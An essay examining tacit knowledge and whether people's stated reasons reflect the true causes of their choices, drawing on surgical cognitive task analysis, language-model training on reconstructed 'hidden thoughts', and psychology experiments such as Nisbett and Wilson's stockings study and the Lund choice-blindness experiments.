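Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, called knowledge that people can't put into words tacit. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering towards the side they are falling to, but few of them could tell you so, let alone how sharply they turn. A bicycle that leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed v has to follow a curve of radius

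r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 117 metres at twice that speed. Riders manage this without the formula, and knowing it wouldn't help anyone learn to ride.

Medical researchers have tried to count what experts leave out. In one study, researchers filmed three expert colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and transcribed what they said. The researchers then interviewed the surgeons using cognitive task analysis, a set of techniques for drawing out the actions and decisions behind a skilled performance. They used the interviews to compile a checklist of 26 practical steps and a table of 16 points that require thought or judgement. One surgeon had described only half of the practical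 steps while teaching.

Another team studied an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. They filmed three experts teaching it and interviewed three other surgeons to help list its steps. Researchers in this field commonly say that experts may omit half or more of the steps and decisions a learner needs. Their usual explanation is that practice has made the knowledge automatic, so experts no longer notice using it.

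These counts come from a handful of surgeons, and the lists include only what surgeons could describe under careful questioning. Both the lists and the lessons may leave out some steps, so the true number of omissions could be higher. But the omissions that researchers counted aren't tacit in Polanyi's strict sense, because surgeons could describe them when asked.

A reader can't ask a surgeon what a textbook leaves out, but can compare the textbook with others. If six surgeons each wrote a textbook and independently left out half the steps, only one step in 64 would be missing from all six books. But if practice makes the same steps automatic for every surgeon, they may all leave out those steps, and reading six books would recover little more than reading one.

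### When judgements reveal what experts can't explain

Knowledge that an expert can't state may still leave a trace in text, as one of Polanyi's own examples suggests. He described how the police gave witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. By choosing among them, witnesses could put together a face they knew but couldn't describe.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, makes a similar argument about AI. If a model accurately predicts people's judgements, he says, it effectively contains the tacit knowledge behind them. He represents a case by p features, q₁ to qₚ, each of which is either +1 or −1, and a judgement a as their weighted sum:

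a = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₚqₚ

In this model, an expert has two sets of weights. One set produces her judgements, and she reports the other when asked how she makes them.

Suppose a baker scores how well dough will rise. In her judgements, warmth (+1 for a warm kitchen, −1 for a cool one) has a weight of 3 and wetness (+1 for wet dough, −1 for dry) has a weight of 1. She tells her apprentice that wetness matters more. But in a warm kitchen, she gives a wet dough 3 + 1 = 4 and a dry one 3 − 1 = 2. If the apprentice knows that she adds these two features, he can work out both weights from the two scores and see that her explanation is wrong.

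Real judgements vary, but the apprentice can average out much of the variation. If the baker's scores typically vary by two points from day to day, averaging 100 scores for each kind of dough gives a result accurate to about 0.2 points. Features whose effects depend on one another are harder to deal with. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so learning such judgements takes either a vast number of examples or a good idea of which combinations matter.

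Records from several experts can fill some of the gaps. In one of Cunningham's examples, one person's answers reveal the second weight and another person's reveal the third. A computer that learns from both sets of answers can then answer a question that neither person could.

Cunningham also argues that such a model could create things that people can recognize but not produce. He cites an experiment that trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. But he notes that the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' standards, so the result isn't clear evidence that the model had captured tacit knowledge.

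The argument fails when the records omit something the expert was responding to. Suppose the baker uses warm and cool kitchens equally often, but nobody writes down the temperature. Some wet doughs score 4 and others −2, and the apprentice can't tell why. His best prediction is the average, 1, which is always off by three points, and more records of the same kind won't improve it.

A missing feature can also go unnoticed. If the kitchen is warm whenever the dough is wet, and cool whenever it is dry, every wet dough scores 4 and every dry one −4. A model could predict these scores perfectly by giving wetness a weight of 4 and ignoring warmth. The mistake would show only when somebody made, say, a wet dough in a cool kitchen. Accurate prediction therefore shows that a model works for cases like the recorded ones, but not that it captures the expert's reasons.

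Some written records suit this kind of learning much better than others. Chess transcripts are nearly ideal, since the moves determine the position each player faced. A restaurant review records the critic's verdict on a soup but not how the soup tasted, so a model trained on thousands of reviews may write convincing ones and still have no way to judge a new soup.

Movement skills are usually the hardest to recover from text. A cyclist responds to changes in balance many times a minute and writes none of them down. GPT-4 was also worse at rating movement than at rating the senses, although rating how much a task involves the hands is much easier than doing the task. A sensor could record the bicycle's lean, speed and steering, and a model could learn to ride from those numbers. The tacit knowledge used in riding therefore does leave traces, but it is hard to learn from text because nobody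 writes down the relevant details.

### Writing down the missing thoughts

Web pages hardly ever come with a record of what their authors were thinking. Ruan and colleagues, who improved a small model's mathematics by adding invented thoughts to its training text, treat those thoughts as a hidden variable. If X is a text and Z is the thought behind it, then

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the thought, and the second is the probability of the text given that thought. A language model can estimate both if the thought is written as text, so Ruan and colleagues represent every thought in words. Wordless thoughts can still be included, since a sentence can describe them, but their form is lost.

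GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the first set of thoughts, supplying the background knowledge and reasoning that it judged to be missing from each passage. The researchers trained a smaller model on these, so that it could both infer a thought from a text and predict a text from a thought. They then used it to improve its own training data in a loop:

1. The model writes several candidate thoughts for each passage, four by default.
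2. It gives each candidate a weight of p(Z, X) / q(Z | X), where q(Z | X) is the probability with which it proposed that thought.
3. A random draw selects one candidate, with heavier ones more likely to win, and the researchers add it to the passage.
4. They train a new model on the expanded text, and that model writes the next round of thoughts.

A thought gets more weight if it is probable in itself and makes the text probable. Dividing by q(Z | X) corrects for the model proposing some thoughts more often than others. With enough candidates, the selected thoughts follow Bayes' rule, applied to the model's own probabilities.

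The smaller model improved for at least three rounds. Training on the thoughts also helped more than training on extra text. On the MATH problems, the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts scored 25.4%. A model given the same amount of training on new web pages scored 11.2%, and one trained on pages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include detailed reasoning scored 19.4%.

In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tried a similar approach on scientific web pages and American court opinions. They had one of Google's Gemma models write the thoughts that might have preceded each text, then trained a related model on the thoughts and texts together. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the original model scored 65.8%. Training on the scientific texts alone raised this to 67.3%, and adding the thoughts raised it to 69.1%. The thoughts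 helped most on the hardest questions.

Adding the thoughts behind court opinions to the training text improved scores even in science and mathematics. The original model scored 64.0% on those subjects, the model trained on plain legal text scored 66.2%, and the one trained on legal text with thoughts scored 68.3%. Learning how particular judges reached their decisions is unlikely to make a model better at physics, so it probably learned more generally to work through a problem before answering.

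Some of the thoughts also look unlike what the writer probably went through. In one example, a court explains why it will remove certain details about two companies from its published decision. In the thoughts that Ishibashi and colleagues generated, the writer considers a general argument about confidentiality, finds it too vague, and then, with an "Aha!", thinks of the harm disclosure would do to the companies' competitive position. But the court wrote that all three parties agreed on what to remove, so the judge may have taken the reason from their submissions.

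Bayes' rule shows why better training can't be relied on to correct such errors. Among the pupils who wrote "324", one used algebra and another recited the squares. If both methods always give the right answer, reading it doesn't change the odds between them. If the model's prior odds favor algebra five to one, it will attribute algebra to five-sixths of these pupils, even in a class where everyone recites. The prior odds in Ruan and colleagues' loop came originally from thoughts that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so they reflect how that model explains an answer, which may not be how pupils find it.

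The weights also count against dead ends. Someone who spent a week on a failed proof before finding a short one had the failed idea, but that idea may do little to make the published proof more probable. A model that gives more weight to simple thoughts that predict the text will usually leave it out. Ruan and colleagues describe their generated thoughts as having "a consistent and clean form". That form is probably good for teaching a model mathematics, but real thinking seldom has it.

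### Drafts and keystrokes

Both projects judged the thoughts by how much they helped a model. Researchers would need a record from the time of writing to tell whether a thought was the author's.

Drafts are the oldest such record. T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* opens with the line "April is the cruellest month", but the surviving typescript, published in 1971, begins with more than fifty lines about a drunken night out, which Eliot crossed out. It's hard to see how anyone could have inferred those lines from the poem he published in 1922. Readers can learn things from drafts that no analysis of the finished text could reveal, because drafts are additional evidence.

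A keystroke log is more detailed, because it records every key a writer presses and when, including text they later delete. It could show that an essayist wrote her conclusion first, or changed "certainly" to "probably" and then to "perhaps". If the pupils worked on a computer, the log would show the algebra that one of them typed and erased before handing in the answer. But for pupils who worked in their heads, it would show only a pause followed by three digits, which could fit either method.

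Pauses in longer writing are just as ambiguous. A novelist who stops for twenty seconds may be planning a chapter, searching for an adjective or watching a bird. Asking her to think aloud would fill in some of the pauses, but her reports may not be accurate. Such reports would also hide the form of some thoughts. The woman who wondered about the truck would have had to put her thought into words to report it, so a transcript would make it look like inner speech.

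Even with these limits, logs would allow a fairer test of reconstructed thoughts. Researchers could record many people writing about the same subject, show a model only the finished texts, and ask it to infer what each person deleted and in what order they wrote the rest. They should then check whether each reconstruction matches its own writer's log better than it matches the others', because a model could otherwise score well just by predicting how people usually write.

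## Do written reasons show what caused a decision?

Asking a writer to think aloud helps only if people report their thinking accurately. The same is true of any letter, memoir or court opinion in which somebody explains a decision. A reader can follow a reason even if it had nothing to do with the decision. This weakens Collingwood's case for expecting deliberate reasons to be among the easiest parts of a mind to recover, which was that a reader can follow them.

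To check a stated reason, researchers need some other way of knowing the cause. They usually change one thing about a situation, such as the order of goods on a table, and see whether people choose differently. If people do, the order affected their choices, whatever reasons they give.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before choosing. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. Nearly everyone denied that position could have affected their choice when asked about it directly.

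Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead anyone to make it. A stocking's weave seems a better reason to prefer it than its place on a table. In another of their examples, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect he consulted a general belief about why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies weren't present.

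If they are right, an outsider with the same general beliefs should explain a person's choices about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. Versions of the file differed in five ways, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities and said how each of the five factors had affected their judgements. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what the effects would be.

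| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgement of her intelligence, but the outsiders guessed it too, since most people know that good grades make a person seem clever. On the other three judgements, the readers were wrong in much the same way as the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

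These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because each correlation compares only five averages. With so few points, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with almost any true value. Averages also can't show whether a particular reader was right about what influenced her, and critics who reanalysed the experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would matter were no better than the participants'.

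In another of their experiments, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, memorising the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, and instead gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it without the pair, and the others may have needed both the pair and the reason they gave. The experiment therefore shows that the students' explanations left something out, but not that any one student's explanation was false.

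### Reasons for a choice they never made

In 2005 a group at Lund University in Sweden published an experiment that can show that a particular explanation is false. *Choice Blindness*, a summary by the group, describes the procedure. An experimenter holds up photographs of two women, and the participant points to the more attractive face. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides one across the table, and the participant picks it up and explains the choice. On some trials, the experimenter has hidden a second card behind each photograph and uses his sleeve to cover a switch, so the participant picks up the rejected face.

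According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), participants pointed out the switch at once on only 13% of these trials, or 26% counting switches they reported only in an interview afterwards. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons could not have been the real ones. For example, someone who had chosen the dark-haired woman cited a love of blondes. The Lund group later found the same effect with the taste of jam, the smell of tea, moral opinions, and voting intentions a week before the 2010 Swedish election.

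If people explain real choices by looking inward and switched ones by guessing, the two kinds of explanation might read differently. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) looked for such differences in a new set of recordings in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. Eighty people each chose between 15 pairs of faces and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenters had switched. After excluding some unusable recordings and the trials on which people noticed the switch, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of switched ones. Around half were brief answers, averaging 20 words. The rest, for which the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, averaged 97 words.

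The researchers had expected huge differences between explanations of real and switched choices. They counted hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, pronouns, nouns, adjectives and much else, but found only two statistically significant differences, both in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about switched ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. With nearly fifty comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about two would be significant by chance, and neither of these differences appeared in the explanations from 2005.

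Johansson and colleagues also compared the meanings of the explanations using latent semantic analysis, which assumes that words with similar meanings appear near similar sets of words. They recorded which words appeared within 15 words of each other in a million words of Swedish text, then condensed this record into 150 numbers for each word. These numbers are the word's coordinates, and the average of the coordinates of all the words in an explanation gives the explanation's location. The researchers then measured the distance between the average location of the real explanations and that of the switched ones, and compared it with the distances they got when they sorted the same explanations into two groups at random, 200 times. This analysis also found little difference between the real and switched explanations.

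Both methods worked well enough to find clear differences between men's and women's explanations, but they could have missed weaker traces. By a standard calculation, a comparison of 117 long explanations with 82 would detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about four times in five. A marker that strong would let a reader classify only about 58% of explanations correctly. The study could easily have missed weaker markers that might still be useful together. Software that combines such markers can tell lies from truths about 60% to 65% of the time, while untrained people do no better than chance.

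Averaging word locations also discards word order. "She looks kinder than the other one" and "the other one looks kinder than she" contain the same words, so they get the same average location. A modern language model would be a stronger test because it accounts for order and context. Someone who had the two photographs could do better still on some trials, by noticing that the explanation praised blonde hair when the person had pointed to the dark-haired woman, but that evidence comes partly from outside the text.

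The Lund group suggests that the similarity casts doubt on the explanations of real choices too, and that confabulation (sincerely giving invented reasons) may be the norm. This doesn't follow from the similarity alone, just as the fact that a good forgery looks like a real banknote doesn't show that most banknotes are forged. If the two kinds of explanation are indistinguishable, a reader can't tell from the wording which kind an explanation is, and needs other evidence about how often people's reasons are right.

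*Restoring sight in choice blindness* questions whether people fail to notice the switch. Researchers in Tübingen ran two computerised versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on switched trials whether or not the participant mentioned a switch. The researchers conclude that people often notice and say nothing, perhaps because they are reluctant to challenge the experimenter.

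Some participants probably did notice and keep quiet, but pupils might also respond to a mismatch that the person hasn't consciously noticed. Afterwards, the researchers told people about the switches before asking which pictures had been wrong, and this may have encouraged some to remember noticing. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided pupil measurements for switches they had missed both times, so the study had little statistical power to detect a difference between those trials and the ones people had noticed.

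If the Tübingen researchers are right, many participants were being polite, and we can learn less about self-knowledge from choice blindness than the Lund group thought. That would make little difference to someone who had only the transcript, because the stated reason would still not be the cause of the choice.

### Reporting steps instead of causes

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended what people say about their thinking as evidence, provided that researchers ask for the right thing at the right time. In their model, people can report whatever is in short-term memory, which holds the few items they are attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may first work out that 7 times 45 is 315, and can say "315" when they reach it. But they can't say how they know that 3 and 4 make 7, because the answer comes from long-term memory in a single step. They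 also can't report the steps of longer procedures that practice has made automatic.

Timing matters because short-term memory is soon overwritten. People who wait to report a step in their thinking have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which is less reliable, or infer it. Even when asked immediately, they may have to infer why they did something, because they may never have attended to the reason.

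One objection to thinking aloud is that talking might change the thinking. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature of a pair of letters determined the right answer. They solved as many problems as 20 people who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. Asking people for reasons changed their thinking more. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, people who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions.

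Other researchers had claimed that even statements made during a task don't match what people do. In their experiment, people stated a rule and then sorted a card into one of two piles. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated an adequate rule only 48.4% of the time. They seemed to know more than they could say. But anyone who doesn't know the rule will still pick the right pile half the time. If k is the share of cards for which a person knows the answer, then

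k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718

which gives k = 0.436. People therefore stated an adequate rule at least as often as they knew the answer. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. A statement made just before a choice can thus predict it almost perfectly, at least when the task is simple and the statement is a plan for carrying it out.

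Ericsson and Simon argue that the researchers in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked people for information they could not have remembered. For example, a shopper can remember the order in which she looked at the stockings, but not what she would have chosen if the order had been different, so she can only guess whether it mattered.

The two sides also interpret a 1931 experiment differently. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord. The twirling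 helped no one, but everyone in this group credited it instead of the moving cord.

Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people pick the most plausible cause. Ericsson and Simon point out that Maier also found that everyone who remembered reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, while those who remembered a single flash of insight did not. They suggest that the second group attended to the hint too briefly to form a lasting memory of it. If so, a recording of them thinking aloud might have captured a mention of it.

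Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know what they are attending to and can report intermediate results, and Ericsson and Simon agree that people who have to name causes may make them up. Thinking aloud probably wouldn't have revealed the effect of position on which stockings shoppers chose either. A shopper might have accurately reported thinking that the last pair felt softer, and never mentioned position because she wasn't considering it. A report made at the time is good evidence of the steps it mentions, but poor evidence that nothing else influenced the outcome.

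### When people know what mattered to them

People are much better at reporting what influenced them when the influences are in plain view. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option came with nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, the participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. This method assumes that people mostly choose what they prefer, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

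The correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. These averages include people who considered only one attribute and so only had to name it, who were about half the participants in the studies of homes. Without them, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When 147 decision scientists and others in the field predicted the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

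People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Some had added up all nine with different weights, while others had used shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important one. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-knowledge. They showed each of a new group of observers all the choices one earlier participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. The observers' answers correlated with the estimated weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the figures for the people who had made the choices. The models had estimated the weights from the same choices, so the observers had enough evidence but couldn't extract as much from it. The people who had made the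 choices must have had another source of information, most likely their memory of what they had focused on.

This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people generally explain themselves no better than outsiders do. But the conditions favoured accurate reports, because the researchers spelled out the attributes, told participants at the start to notice how they chose, and asked for their weights straight after 100 similar choices. The questions also covered only the listed attributes and a few common shortcuts, so a habit of picking the option on the right could have gone unreported, as it did in the stockings experiment.

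A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge about food. After 471 people had each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, the attribute that seemed to matter most in a person's choices matched the one that person ranked first only 12.9% of the time. Random guessing would give about 11%. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine attributes mattered to someone, so some mismatches may come from errors in the estimates.

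### What a written reason is evidence of

Saying that one thing caused another implies that the second would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without the first. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so a writer who names a cause usually has to infer it. Inferring the cause is easier for someone who was following a rule. A renter who has decided to take whichever home is larger knows that she would have taken the other one if it had been larger, which may be why participants did so well in the studies of homes.

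Nisbett and Wilson likewise expected university admissions officers and car mechanics to describe fairly accurately what they weigh, because their training tells them what to consider. By the same reasoning, an engineer's report on why she condemned a bridge is probably a better guide to that decision than a letter about why she ended her marriage is to that one.

Most written reasons also come well after the decision. A mathematician who writes "tried induction, no good" in her notebook records a step soon after taking it, but if she explains in a memoir why she gave up mathematics, she names a cause perhaps decades later. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget the details and fill the gaps with general beliefs. Writers have more time than interviewees to remember what happened, but they may also use it to tidy the story.

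A written reason is better evidence of what caused a decision if a stranger would not have guessed it. Someone who writes that he changed jobs for the money may be right, but he might well have written the same thing if the real cause had been a quarrel he has half forgotten, so his statement is weak evidence. If he writes that he left because the office smelt of oranges, the reason is more likely to come from his own memory, because no general belief about why people leave jobs would have suggested it. Common explanations cause the same problem when a language model reconstructs a writer's thoughts. The model has learned from other people's explanations, so its reconstruction may match the writer's account only because both draw on the same mistaken belief.

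A writer's reputation for self-knowledge is little help in judging whether their stated reasons caused a decision. In Morris and colleagues' studies, people's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who scored higher on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were not reliably more accurate.

Even a false explanation can be good evidence of what the writer believes about himself. A man who says he picked a photograph because he loves blondes may sincerely believe that he loves them, even if that isn't why he made his choice, unless he noticed the switch and was being polite. Such a belief may also affect what he does next. The Lund group found that when people chose again after a switch, they tended to prefer the face they had originally rejected.

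In August 1914, Kafka wrote in his diary that his talent had pushed everything else into the background. He may have been wrong about why he had so little to say about the war. But he was writing for himself, with no experimenter to please, so the entry is better evidence that he saw himself as having room for only one subject.
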